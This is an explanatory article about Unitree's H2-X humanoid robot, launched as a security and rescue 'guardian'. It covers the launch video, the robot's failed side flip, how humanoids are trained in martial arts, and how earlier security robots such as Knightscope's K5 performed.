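# Humanoid robots as security guards: the debate over Unitree's H2-X

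## The H2-X launch and the discussion it started

On 21 October 2026 Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, China, presented a humanoid robot named the H2-X "Kung Fu Legend Guardian". Unitree was already well known for humanoids that dance and perform martial arts. It presented the H2-X as a security and emergency rescue robot in a one-minute video that shows it stepping between a woman and a man with a knife and lifting a car off a trapped figure. The next day Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’* (2026) described a "heated discussion" among Chinese and foreign internet users, some of whom looked forward to humanoids working as security guards.

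### Unitree and the H2 platform

Unitree sells more humanoids than almost any other company in a still-small market. Companies sold about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reproduced by the Macao Government Information Bureau, and Chinese firms accounted for more than 80 percent of them. AgiBot of Shanghai ranked first with 31.9 percent of installations, and Unitree ranked second. Unitree's founder and chief executive, Wang Xingxing, said in October 2026 that the company had produced roughly 10,000 to 20,000 units of the G1, a smaller humanoid, since May 2024, which would make it the world's best-selling model. Ranking behind AgiBot means Unitree had fewer than about 5,100 installations in 2025, so Wang's figure is consistent with Counterpoint's ranking if much of the G1 output dates from 2026.

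Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that on 19 August 2026 Unitree became the first humanoid robot maker to list on China's A-share market, where shares of mainland companies trade in yuan. Shareholders as well as customers now watch its product launches.

The H2-X belongs to the same family as the H2, which Unitree launched in October 2025. Unitree lists the H2 as 1,820 millimetres tall, about the height of a tall man, and about 70 kilograms with its battery. It has 31 degrees of freedom, which are the axes about which its joints can turn. A human elbow has one and a shoulder has three. The H2 has six in each leg, seven in each arm, three at the waist and two at the head.

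Engineers measure a joint's strength in newton-metres, the unit of torque, or turning force. One newton-metre is the torque from a one-newton push (about the weight of a small apple) applied one metre from the axis. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported up to 360 newton-metres in the H2's legs and 120 in its arms. A joint delivering 360 newton-metres could hold about 37 kilograms at the end of a level bar one metre long, and one delivering 120 could hold about 12. These maximum figures for single joints are not enough to work out how hard the robot pushes or kicks, which also depends on its speed, mass and stance.

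The H2 has a two-lens camera, an array of microphones and a loudspeaker. Its onboard computer can reach 2,070 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), a figure that measures the chip's capacity but doesn't show what the software can recognise. Unitree lists no hands for the standard H2 and a choice of optional models for the H2 EDU, its version for research and teaching. A guard needs hands to use doors, keys and radios.

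It is uncertain whether any of these figures apply to the H2-X. On the day of the launch, 新浪科技's *宇树科技发布人形机器人“H2-X 功夫传奇”* (2026), from the Chinese portal Sina, noted that Unitree had not published the new robot's configuration. 凤凰网科技's *宇树发布H2-X“功夫传奇”机器人，这次主打“守护”* (2026), from the technology desk of the Phoenix news site, listed the H2's specifications but warned readers not to apply them to the H2-X until official specifications were available. Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026) reported on 26 October, five days after the launch, that Unitree had still not announced a price or sales plan, or confirmed whether the H2-X keeps the H2's joints, motors, sensors and control systems.

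The same newspaper put the list price of a standard H2 at $29,900, though Unitree's product page directs buyers to the sales department. That figure is the closest there is to a price for the H2-X, but it is a weak guide. Stronger motors or a larger battery would raise the cost, and according to TechRadar's *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot*, the machine is unlikely to go on general sale.

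### From the launch to 25 October

Unitree launched the H2-X on a Wednesday afternoon. 第一财经's *宇树科技发布人形机器人“H2-X 功夫传奇”* (2026), a one-line news flash from the financial outlet Yicai, is timestamped 15:30 Beijing time. Unitree released the launch video on its Chinese video channel, YouTube and X. On X, the company promised that the robot would "serve and guard you", said it could operate for up to about eight hours while standing still, and asked people to use it "safely and in a friendly manner".

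That request echoes Unitree's slogan for the H2 a year earlier, "born to serve everyone safely and friendly", recorded in eWeek's *Unitree H2* (2025). The new wording narrows "everyone" to "you", because a bodyguard serves one person and may have to act against another. Free Press Journal, citing Interesting Engineering, reported that Unitree also advised onlookers to stay two to three metres away, but a robot shielding someone with its body must be closer to that person than that.

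Unitree described the robot's purpose only in outline. *宇树科技发布人形机器人“H2-X”，站立续航约8小时* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reported that the video showed scenes of home security and of rescue after traffic accidents. Unitree also mentioned putting out fires. These are very different jobs, and the company did not specify which of them a customer could expect the robot to do, where, or under whose supervision.

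On Thursday 22 October, while the video was spreading, Unitree hosted its partners at the World Physical AI Conference in Hangzhou. Wang told the audience that embodied intelligence, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, could reach its "ChatGPT moment" in the following year, when robots would break through in understanding and carrying out real-world tasks. He then widened his estimate, saying the breakthrough would most likely come within one to two years, or two to three. When something goes wrong, a guard mostly has to understand an unfamiliar situation and act on it. Unitree had presented the H2-X as a guardian the day before, but by Wang's own account the ability that matters most for that job was still to come. At the same event, an H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip.

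Unitree's shares still rose 20 percent on Friday 23 October and closed at 624 yuan, which valued the company at about 252 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). On Sunday 25 October the newspaper asked Unitree about the robot's fall and got no reply. On Monday the shares climbed by more than 9 percent at one point in the morning, and 中国证券报's *宇树科技，一度涨超9%，攀至A股第五高价股* (2026), from the China Securities Journal, described Unitree's humanoids as moving quickly from stage performance to practical use. The share price is poor evidence for that, because Wang's forecast and the launch reached the market in the same two days and the rise cannot be credited to the H2-X alone. Traders were also betting on Unitree's future earnings, and the H2-X, which had no price or sale date, had so far contributed nothing to earnings.

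### The Global Times article of 22 October

The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times set the subject of the debate on the Thursday afternoon with an article under a headline that described the launch as "sparking discussion on humanoid robots serving as security guards". In the article's most hopeful remark, unnamed users imagined that a single humanoid would one day be more than enough to watch the house, given how fast the industry was developing.

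Lu Xixin, a user of the Chinese platform Weibo, took the idea most seriously. Lu called the manufacture of humanoid guards "a natural development trend" and added that the key lay in the control technology, which had to ensure that the robots would "do good, not harm". The video could not demonstrate such control, and Lu did not explain what it would consist of.

Other Weibo users wrote about rescue or entertainment. Wangxiumeihui called the rescue application "very practical". Another user recalled that three years earlier "this thing could hardly stand steady" and was already looking forward to the Spring Festival Gala, the televised New Year show on which Unitree's humanoids have appeared several times. The topic that reached Weibo's trending list on the Thursday was about the H2-X lifting a car to rescue people, so the wider Chinese public seems to have first heard of it as a rescue robot.

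The newspaper included two comments from X. Ray Wang, writing in Japanese, described the H2-X as a development of the H2 for security, emergency response and patrols. Darius Dawid found the running time impressive but argued that the future of humanoids would depend on factors such as autonomy, safety and reliability. "China is moving incredibly fast," he wrote, and asked to see what the machine could do in the real world.

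The article quotes mostly enthusiastic comments. Only three of the six mention guarding, and only Lu and Dawid attach a condition to their approval. None mentions the risk that the robot might hurt a bystander, mistake a harmless person for an attacker, or use more force than a situation warrants. Global Times wrote that most Weibo users were amazed by the technology but gave no count. Because the newspaper selected the comments, they don't measure how many people in China or elsewhere would accept a humanoid guard. The hopes people expressed cover two very different jobs. A robot could watch a house and report what it notices without touching anyone, but protecting a person from a knife means physical contact with a violent person.

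The idea of using humanoids as security guards was also older than the H2-X. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that EngineAI, a rival in Shenzhen, was suggesting its own full-sized humanoids could work as security guards and museum guides. Unitree differed by making physical intervention against an attacker the selling point.

### Reactions elsewhere

State media focused largely on the acrobatics. *秀我中国｜会功夫的机器人来了 续航8小时*, a short Chinese item by Xinhua reporters 刘 and 朱 (2026), gave the robot's full Chinese name, which ends in the word for "guard" or "protect", and then described its limb strength, rolls and flying kicks. In English, Xinhua's *Meet "real-life robot superhero"* (2026) asked readers which move impressed them most.

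Foreign outlets called the robot a "bodyguard". The word appeared in headlines from TechRadar, Futurism and the Russian state agency РИА Новости, in *Китайская компания показала гуманоидного робота-телохранителя* (2026). Antipov (2026) was more sardonic in *Китайский Терминатор получил новую работу. Теперь он спасает людей от людей*, written for a Russian information-security site. He wrote that the "Chinese Terminator" had found a new job saving people from people, and pointed out that the rescues were staged.

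One of the earliest cautions came from China. Within half an hour of the first news flash, 凤凰网科技 warned in bold type that the scenes did not show that the robot could carry out such rescues autonomously in a real environment. Landymore (2026) raised fuller concerns about bystanders and force on 23 October in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot*. He asked whether customers should expect the robot to start fighting whenever they felt threatened, and whether it would recognize when to intervene without an order. He also argued that one of the rescues in the video would have injured the child it was meant to save, and recalled earlier cases in which a G1 had kicked people. His short news article is not based on any tests, but it is useful to buyers because it raises questions that nobody quoted by Global Times the day before had asked.

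The accident in Hangzhou changed the tone on Weibo somewhat. In comments Global Times printed on 25 October, some users said such errors should be rare even in a machine not yet in mass production, while others thought them natural in a developing technology. One user wanted stiffer structures, and another wanted more spare strength in the design and extensive testing. These users were concerned with whether the robot would hold together, and still did not mention the people who might be standing next to it.

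### Autonomous, teleoperated and pre-programmed operation

Much of the disagreement depends on what controlled the robot in the video, which Unitree had not made clear by 26 October. Free Press Journal and Landymore both named three possibilities.

A pre-programmed robot carries out movements set in advance, whatever happens around it. Such a guard might walk a stored route through a warehouse, stop at the loading door, turn its head and play a recorded warning. It would play the same warning whether it faced a burglar, a cleaner or no one. Its balance control may still react to a bump or an uneven floor to keep it upright, but this does not affect whom it addresses or strikes.

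A person steers a teleoperated robot from a distance. For example, a guard in a control room might see a man at the fence through the robot's camera, walk the robot towards him and speak to him through its loudspeaker. The guard, not the robot, has to judge whether the man is an intruder or an employee who has lost his pass, using a camera picture and a radio link that may lag or fail.

An autonomous robot uses its own sensors to choose and carry out its actions, without a human operator. If a man is standing at a fence, the software has to determine whether he is an intruder and then whether to call for help, approach him or block his way. No person looks at the scene before the robot moves, so nobody can catch a mistake first.

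One machine can combine the modes. It could patrol autonomously, hand over to an operator when it detects a person, and perform a pre-programmed kick when the operator presses a button. An edited film of the kick would look the same whichever mode produced it, but the buyer would be getting very different things. A teleoperated guard needs a trained person on every shift, which removes part of the expected saving. A pre-programmed guard cannot respond to an attack unless someone recognises it and triggers the movement. Only an autonomous guard matches the hope of a humanoid that watches the house by itself, but software would then decide whether to use force on a person.

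## What the launch video and the failed flip show

A film of a robot is good evidence that it made a movement at least once. A buyer also needs to know how often the movement succeeds, who or what controlled it, and whether it would work in an unprepared place. Unitree demonstrated the H2-X publicly twice within two days. Everything succeeds in the edited film, but the live side flip ended with a broken leg.

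Editing can hide how often a stunt fails. Suppose a stunt works one time in five. A crew that films ten attempts has about an 89 percent chance of getting at least one good take, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. The finished clip would look the same as one of a stunt that works every time. Press coverage of the launch doesn't give the number of takes for any scene.

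### The scenes in the video

*유니트리 H2-X 공개* (2026), from the South Korean technology newspaper ETNews, reports that the film opens with the H2-X jumping over a passenger car. The robot then dents a car door with a kick and hits a bonnet with its elbow. Landymore saw a punch to the door instead of a kick, which suggests that viewers can't reliably make out such details in a few seconds of fast footage.

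The dents are less impressive than they look. The outer panel of a car door is usually metal about a millimetre thick, and a strong person can dent one with a foot. Carmakers design bonnets to give way under a pedestrian's head. Staying upright is harder than making a dent, because the kick pushes the robot backwards with equal force, and a robot on one leg has little to brace against. Nobody has published a measured force for these blows. The car also stood still, at a distance the crew could set in advance. If a person stepped back half a metre, the same kick would miss, and the robot would have to stop its swinging leg by itself.

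The setting changes to a scrapyard at night, where the robot leaps from a red container, regains its balance and throws a series of punches and kicks. *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, put the platform's height at about 4 metres and described a forward roll that cushioned the landing. A body that falls 4 metres reaches √(2 × 9.81 × 4), or about 8.9 metres per second (32 kilometres an hour). If the H2-X weighs about 70 kilograms, like the H2, and stops over half a metre, the ground pushes on it with an average force of roughly 6,200 newtons, nine times its weight. Rolling lengthens the stop and turns some of the downward motion into forward motion.

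The scene in which the robot lands and then throws punches is the video's best evidence that the machine tolerates impact, provided no cable or soft ground helped. A cut between the landing and the punches would weaken that evidence, because a different robot could have thrown the punches.

Reporters disagreed about what happens in the scene with the knife. 观察者网 described the robot blocking an attack, Landymore wrote that it scares the man off, and the Vietnamese news site VnExpress reported in *Robot hộ vệ có thể nâng bổng ôtô* (2026) that it disarms him. A robot can block a path by standing in it, and whether it scares the man off depends on how easily he is frightened. Disarming him would be by far the hardest thing in the film, because taking a knife out of a moving hand requires fingers, fast vision and a firm grip.

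On the most cautious reading, the robot took up a position close to two people in a rehearsed scene. The attacker was a performer who knew what the robot would do and was not trying to get past it. The reports do not mention the attacker feinting, struggling over the robot's arm or trying to walk round it to reach the woman. VnExpress noted that Unitree had not explained how the robot detects people or recognises danger, so the robot may have been unable to tell the two performers apart.

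The force needed to lift the car can be estimated with basic mechanics. Lifting a car by its front bumper turns it about its rear axle, like a lever. A small car might weigh 1,400 kilograms, with 60 percent of its weight on the front wheels, 2.7 metres between the axles and 0.9 metres from the front axle to the bumper. Raising its front wheels off the ground would take 1,400 × 9.81 × (0.6 × 2.7) ÷ 3.6, or about 6,200 newtons, the weight of 630 kilograms.

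VnExpress cautioned that a joint's peak torque doesn't determine how much a robot can lift. The load on a joint also depends on how far it is from the line along which the force acts. For the same car, with half the load on each leg and the knees 5 centimetres off that line, each knee needs about 155 newton-metres, well below the H2's peak of 360. In a deep squat, with the knees 20 centimetres off the line, each needs about 620. A robot could therefore lift the front of the car on nearly straight legs but not from a deep squat.

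鞭牛士Bianews' *宇树机器人侧空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, described the lift as a brief exertion. A rescuer has to hold the car up until someone else drags the victim out, and a robot that gives way early would drop the car on the victim. The weight of the car in the film is also unknown, and a car without an engine would be far easier to lift at the front.

### How engineers teach a humanoid martial arts

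Unitree has not explained how it produced the H2-X's moves. In published research, much of it on Unitree's smaller G1, engineers typically record a person's movements, adapt the recording to the robot's body, train a controller in simulation to copy it, and load the controller onto the robot.

Recording usually means motion capture, in which a performer wears sensors or markers and software logs the position of each limb many times a second. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, recorded professional boxers this way and mirrored left and right to double the material to about 30 minutes. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *KungfuAthleteBot*, instead cut 197 ordinary training videos of national-level martial artists into 1,726 clips and used software to reconstruct the body's movements. Video is cheap, but the software makes physical mistakes, and the reconstructed body tends to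 float during jumps and sink its feet into the floor on landing. Lei and colleagues corrected the jumps so that the body drops by ½gt² in the first t seconds after its highest point, as gravity requires.

The next step, retargeting, fits the motion to a robot with different proportions and joints. It produces a reference, a list of the positions that the robot's joints and body should have at each moment.

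The reference doesn't specify how hard the motors must push. The controller learns this by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. It trains in a physics simulator, where a fall can't damage the robot, and Lei and colleagues ran 8,192 simulations at once.

In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) scored their controller on how closely selected body parts matched a reference motion in position, orientation, speed and rate of turning. Each of these four measures adds exp(−E/σ²) to the score, where E is the mean squared error and σ is a typical error they set from experience. This value falls from 1 for a perfect match to 0.37 for an error of size σ. They subtracted penalties for pushing a joint towards its limits, for jerky commands and for body parts hitting each other. They ended an attempt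 as soon as the torso, a hand or a foot strayed too far from the reference, and started new attempts more often from the parts of the motion where earlier ones had failed.

A simulator never matches a real machine exactly, and the mismatch makes agile skills hard to transfer. *ASAP* (2025) is one attempt to learn the mismatch and compensate for it. More often, engineers randomly vary the simulated world during training, hoping the real one falls within the range. Liao and colleagues varied the friction of the floor, the calibration of the joints and the torso's centre of mass. Lei and colleagues also varied the robot's mass and the strength of gravity.

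The results have improved quickly. KungfuBot, a 2025 system from Xie and colleagues, transferred martial-arts motions to a real robot with high quality, but Liao and colleagues judged that it could handle only single short motions. BeyondMimic followed reference motions several minutes long and performed jumping spins, sprints and cartwheels on real hardware.

Lei and colleagues tested four controllers in simulation on seven of the hardest motions, including a backflip, a 360-degree side flip and a five-minute Tai Chi routine. Each controller made six attempts at each motion. Two general-purpose controllers, TWIST and GMT, failed all 42 attempts. A third, SONIC, completed 14, all in the running strike, the one-legged stand and the Tai Chi, and failed every flip. KungfuAthleteBot completed all 42, but it had the advantage of training on these motions, while the other three were built to follow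 any motion they were given.

The side flip, the kind of move the H2-X failed in Hangzhou, was hard to learn even in simulation. A controller that had to track the flip closely from the start plateaued at a score of 7.8, while one that started with looser tracking requirements eventually reached 54.6.

Six successes in six attempts don't rule out a high failure rate. A move that fails 39 percent of the time would still succeed six times in a row about one time in twenty. The attempts were also simulated, using a model of the G1, which weighs about half as much as an H2. On a real G1, Lei and colleagues focused on getting up after a fall. When their controller succeeded, it took about 0.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 to 6.7 seconds for earlier methods. They warned that getting up aggressively strains the machine and raises the risk to people nearby.

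### Copying a motion and facing an opponent

Motion tracking works because the engineers know the right movement in advance. Liao and colleagues' tracking controller receives the reference movement, the error in the torso's position, and measurements of the robot's own joints and motion. It receives no camera images, so a person who walked into the path of a kick wouldn't change its inputs until the foot touched them. Liao and colleagues added a second controller that combines learned motions to reach a point or avoid an obstacle. This is a step towards reacting, but an obstacle doesn't adapt to the robot's moves as an opponent would.

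The right move in a fight depends on what the opponent does next. To handle this, Yin and colleagues first trained a tracker on the boxing recordings, then compressed its skills into a code of 32 numbers. A second controller could use this code to select plausible boxing movements without relearning how to stand. They trained this controller first against an opponent that stood still, then against other learning controllers.

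A controller whose training stopped after it faced a motionless opponent lost 95 percent of its simulated bouts against the fully trained one. Another, which learned only by fighting and controlled all 29 joints directly, lost every bout. A bout ended when any part of a robot except its feet touched the ground. The 95 percent figure is directly relevant to Unitree's film because the parked car in it is also a motionless target.

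Yin and colleagues then had two real G1s box each other. The robots kept their balance and exchanged blows, but each located its opponent through an external motion-capture system that tracked markers on the pelvis 100 times a second, and a man with a knife would not be wearing markers. In simulation, 68.5 percent of the finished controller's attempted punches landed, but a blow only had to exceed 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, to count. The result is therefore little evidence that the robot could stop an opponent it can reach.

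In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), two G1s also learn to box through self-play. Each robot earns rewards for draining the other's "hit points", closing the distance and winning. A guard would need a very different goal, such as ending a confrontation with as little contact as possible and stopping once the other person gives up.

Public robot fights are weaker evidence of reactive skill, because people often control the robots and a well-timed counterpunch may show only the operator's reflexes. The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, let its 53 fighting teams choose remote, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous control. According to Beijing Daily's *机器人自由搏击高度还原真人规则* (2026), a person in a motion-capture suit could also control a robot. *China's humanoid robot fighting leagues, explained*, from the trade site Modern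 Robotics & A.I., describes a similar mix of human operators, onboard AI and recorded human movement in the URKL, a league that EngineAI runs with its own T800 robots.

A more telling incident occurred on the league's opening night in July, when a robot lost its head, along with the sensors in it, and kept throwing punches until the end of the match (Zhang, 2026, *Robots battle with punches, high kicks and even fight on*). The organisers presented this as a sign of durability. It also means that the robot could keep striking after losing part of its ability to sense what was in front of it, which would be alarming in a guard.

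### The failed side flip in Hangzhou

On Thursday 22 October, the day after the launch, a white H2-X performed kung fu moves on black mats at Unitree's partner conference. It attempted a side flip, failed to steady itself on landing and fell heavily on its side. Its right lower leg came off at the joint. 新浪科技, which carried an account from the technology site TechWeb, added that some reports described sparks at the knee.

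A robot has few ways to correct a flip once it has left the ground. It has nothing to push against, so it can't change the path of its centre of mass or its total angular momentum until it lands. It can spin faster or slower by tucking or stretching its limbs, but a small error at take-off can still put its feet in the wrong place.

Unitree stayed silent, but TechWeb collected three explanations from outsiders. The first was that the landing put several thousand newtons through the leg, and a sensor delay of a few milliseconds was enough to overload and snap a pin in the joint. The second was that lightweight materials such as carbon fibre might leave the leg with little strength in reserve. The third was that a robot can exert great force without being able to absorb it, so a joint that delivers 360 newton-metres won't necessarily survive a blow of the same size.

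The order of events in the press reports fits the third explanation best. TechWeb and 观察者网 both reported that the robot lost its balance, then fell, and then its leg came off. If they were right, the robot's control failed before its structure did, and the leg broke when the robot hit the mat sideways. A knee works mostly as a hinge, and its motor can resist only forces that bend or straighten it. The pins and housing take a blow from the side, however strong the motor is. But a pin that cracked on landing could also have caused the fall, and no one had published an examination of the broken part. The carbon fibre explanation is a guess, because Unitree had not disclosed what the leg was made of.

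TechWeb also linked the accident to Wang Xingxing's remark the same day that an AI model can generate a difficult command without the robot carrying it out accurately. The link is weak, because a side flip in a stage show is probably rehearsed and nothing suggests that an AI model devised it on the spot. Wang was especially concerned about contact with objects, where both sensor readings and motor movements can be inaccurate. This concern is more relevant to the scenes in the film, since a robot that grips a car or seizes an attacker's arm relies on contact throughout.

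Global Times quoted a Weibo user called Nana, who didn't want people to reject robotics over one mishap but thought the motion algorithms and mechanical design could both be improved.

The stiffer structure and spare strength that other users asked for both have drawbacks. A stiffer leg bends less but passes more of the shock on to the joints. Similarly, Liao and colleagues kept their robot's joints fairly soft because stiff control reduces the give that absorbs an impact. Spare strength, such as a second part that holds if the first one breaks, usually adds weight, and a heavier robot lands harder and does more damage to anyone it falls on. Testing, which one of those users also wanted, doesn't make the robot worse and would show how often the leg breaks.

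Some robot developers agree with the users who found such glitches natural. Guo Yijie, who works on racing humanoids at a Beijing research centre, said that falling is normal in competition and that his team trains its robots to get up quickly (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). The H2-X, however, lost a lower leg and could not get up and carry on. Bianews reported that Unitree had promoted the robot as resistant to falls and impacts, and that users joked that the guardian could not even guard itself.

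### How much one failure can prove

The accident proves that an H2-X can lose a leg in a fall onto a mat, so it is hard to believe that the robot can routinely drop 4 metres and stay intact, whatever happened in the film. But a single fall is not enough to estimate how often the flip fails. If this was the robot's only attempt, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of failure would run from 2.5 percent to 100 percent. If the robot had landed all 99 earlier attempts in rehearsal, its observed failure rate would be only 1 percent.

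Guards don't need to do side flips, so the missed landing is weak evidence of whether a humanoid could do the job. The broken leg matters more, because any two-legged guard will eventually slip on a wet floor or get pushed over, often onto something harder than a mat. If the fall breaks the robot during an emergency, it will stop working and its heavy body may block an exit.

If the H2-X prototype is at too early a stage for one bad fall to count against it, one good take in the launch video can't count for much in its favour either. Customers' experience can't yet settle the matter. Companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited by 观察者网, and 69 percent of them were for research and education, performances and government data collection. A breakdown in any of those settings is mostly an inconvenience.

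A buyer can ask Unitree for the missing numbers. To be 95 percent confident that the robot breaks in fewer than 1 percent of falls, the company would need about 300 falls without a break. If the robot broke in 1 percent of falls, the chance of 300 falls without a break would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. Unitree could test the stand-off with the knifeman the same way, using a rubber knife and a performer told to get past the robot.

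## Whether a robot can do a guard's work

Most guards' shifts consist of checking passes, walking round buildings and watching doors where nothing happens. Few guards ever have to step in front of a knife, as the H2-X does in Unitree's film. Robots, mostly wheeled ones, have done parts of the routine work for about ten years, and their record is the best evidence on whether a humanoid could do the job.

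### The tasks in a guard's job

Security work combines seven tasks, which make different physical demands. "Force" in the table means physical action against a person.

| Task | Legs | Hands | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling entry | No | To search bags or handle keys | If someone refuses to stop |
| Patrolling | On stairs and rough ground | For ordinary doors | No |
| Watching | No | No | No |
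| Reporting | No | No | No |
| Deterring | No | No | No, though the prospect of it may help |
| Helping in emergencies | Often, because lifts may stop | For extinguishers, first aid and carrying | No |
| Intervening | Usually | Usually | Yes |

Fixed cameras and an alarm line can already watch and report, so the case for adding a robot is that it could also act on what it sees. 斯马克机器人版 (2026), in *富人从来不缺给自己洗碗的人*, an essay on the H2-X for the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, argues that a fixed robot arm is useless outside its own square metre, and that a gun turret can't open a door, help an old person up or tell a guest from an intruder. The essay adds that any machine strong enough to work among people will also be strong enough to hurt them, so it will be able to fight whether or not buyers want it to.

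A buyer can also split the job among a gate to control entry, cameras to watch the site, a wheeled robot to patrol its flat parts, and one person to deal with whatever remains. The humanoid has to be better value than that combination, which is a harder test than beating a guard who does everything alone.

A humanoid robot's legs give it a clear advantage on stairs. According to InternetUA's *Помічники поліції* (2026), the DR02, a humanoid from the Hangzhou company DEEP Robotics, can climb steps about 25 centimetres high, while an ordinary stair is about 17 centimetres. Its top walking speed is 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk for a human, so it could follow a guard round a building but not catch anyone who ran.

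### Knightscope's K5 and the New York subway trial

The best-documented security robot is the K5, made by Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company. It is egg-shaped, about five feet tall, and weighs 400 pounds (180 kilograms). Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* reports that it has four cameras that record video without sound, moves at up to 3 miles per hour, and can't climb stairs. It also has no arms. The K5 can watch, report, deter and patrol level floors, but it can't do the rest of a guard's work.

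In September 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, presented a K5 robot that would patrol the Times Square subway station overnight. The city hoped it would deter crime and send live pictures to the police, and passengers could press a button to call for help. Sommerfeldt reported in *NYPD ‘robocop’ no longer patrolling following end of pilot program* that it began work in early October and stopped in early December. Although the city had a six-month contract, the robot was still in storage two months later and never returned to patrol.

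Adams called the robot a good investment because it cost only $9 an hour. Officials had earlier estimated that it would cost $12,250 for seven months. At $9 an hour, that pays for about 1,360 hours, or six and a half hours a night. If the city paid the full amount but the robot patrolled those hours for only two months, each hour cost about $31. Audacy's *NYPD robot ends patrol of Times Square subway station* gave the same total for a four-month pilot, but reported a running cost of $60,000 to $70,000 a year, about three times the officials' estimated rate.

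Two police officers had to accompany the K5 at all times, which Adams suggested was to prevent vandalism. He promised that the escort would end with the pilot, but the robot's patrols ended then too. At a salary of about $80,000 each and 2,080 working hours a year, the two officers cost $77 an hour, more than eight times the robot's advertised hourly price.

The escort also made it impossible to measure the robot's deterrent effect, because thieves who stayed away might have been avoiding the two police officers beside it. Shane Ferro, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, objected that the police could never say what the robot did that the cameras in Times Square weren't already doing. Evidence from places the fixed cameras couldn't see would have been the best answer, but the city didn't publish any.

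### Wheeled security robots in 2026

New York's experience was fairly typical. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published in 2026 with the nonprofit newsroom Proof News, identified at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. The count comes from news articles and contacting contract holders, so it probably misses unpublicised deployments at private sites, where satisfied customers have little reason to talk to reporters. Some programmes ended for lack of money, not because the robots had failed.

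The most useful account of what went wrong comes from San Antonio International Airport, which tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024. The robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way around, and it didn't respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. These failures affected entry control, reporting and patrolling, and better legs or stronger arms would not have fixed most of them. The airport turned down a one-year lease at $21,000, or about $2.40 for each hour of the year. At that price, it would probably have taken the lease if the robot had done even a small part of a guard's work well.

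Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year pilot of a K5 security robot in May 2026, after less than ten months. The robot patrolled a downtown park, where it identified no crimes and led to no tickets or arrests. The record would be the same whether the robot deterred every offender or noticed nothing. To tell which, the city would need crime figures for the park from before the robot arrived, and for similar parks without one.

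Salem, Oregon, had a similar problem with three robots from another company, Daxbot, which patrolled a parking garage for three months. Complaints were "drastically down" after the pilot ended in April, but the police couldn't tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices had caused the drop. In Tempe, Arizona, a visitor filmed himself outwitting a Daxbot that had told him to leave. A spoken order works only on people who expect someone to enforce it, and regular visitors soon learn whether anyone will.

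Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told 404 Media that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" outside their training data. Her objection applies equally to humanoids, because having legs doesn't improve a robot's ability to interpret an ambiguous scene.

Knightscope itself added human guards early in 2026, when it bought a security guard firm, Event Risk. Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, now argues that robots and guards work best together. In September Knightscope (2026) published a guide to every human role in its service, from the person who verifies an alert to the last person on the ground. A month later Knightscope (2026) announced software that it said would let one analyst watch and patrol an entire site from anywhere. The two announcements are compatible, because an analyst who sees an intruder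 on a screen still needs to send somebody.

This strategy has brought in revenue but no profit so far. Knightscope reported third-quarter revenue of $8.7 million, up 177 percent from a year earlier, and a net loss of $11.8 million. Services brought in $8.6 million of the revenue and products only $0.1 million. The guard firm probably accounts for much of the growth, so demand for robots may not have grown as fast. The company has started manufacturing a new model, the K7. Knightscope (2026) announced on 2 December that it would cut its operating cash costs by about $24 million a year.

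### Robots on patrol in China

Chinese police have put humanoids on the street more often than anyone else, almost always beside human officers. In February 2025, a PM01, a 1.38-metre, 40-kilogram robot made by EngineAI, walked with a policeman outside a Shenzhen shopping mall, according to EyeShenzhen's *Robot joins police for routine patrol* (2025). The robot wore police gear. Global Times' *Humanoid robots and DeepSeek AI employees deployed in Shenzhen* described one such robot shaking hands with officers and waving to the crowd. Such a patrol is good publicity, but the officer could have done all of a guard's work without the robot.

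On 30 April 2026 EngineAI's larger T800, which is 1.73 metres tall and weighs 75 kilograms, joined special police on a street patrol in Shenzhen. Liu noted in *Shenzhen's upgraded humanoid patrol robot hits the streets* that the T800 can run and perform spinning kicks, and that many residents stopped to watch. Xinhua's short video *Police dog meets its robot teammates* (2026) shows a humanoid and a robot dog patrolling beside a live police dog in October in Pu'er, in south-west China. Neither report mentions a robot detecting or dealing with an offence.

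Robots have done more real work on traffic duty. In Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, a humanoid blows a whistle when it detects a violation and then makes a corrective gesture. Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* reported that the authorities also plan to use robots to collect evidence, help with drink-driving checks and work at accident scenes. The DR02 did similar work in Hangzhou in early October, reminding cyclists to stop at the line and wear helmets, but it could not issue fines.

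On 1 November, DR02 robots joined a patrol team at four points around a stadium during the Hangzhou Marathon, which had 36,000 runners. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the robots could follow preset routes, move between guard posts and cover the blind spots of fixed cameras. New York failed to demonstrate this kind of benefit. However, the Hangzhou account comes from DEEP Robotics and includes no count of incidents that the fixed cameras missed and a robot caught.

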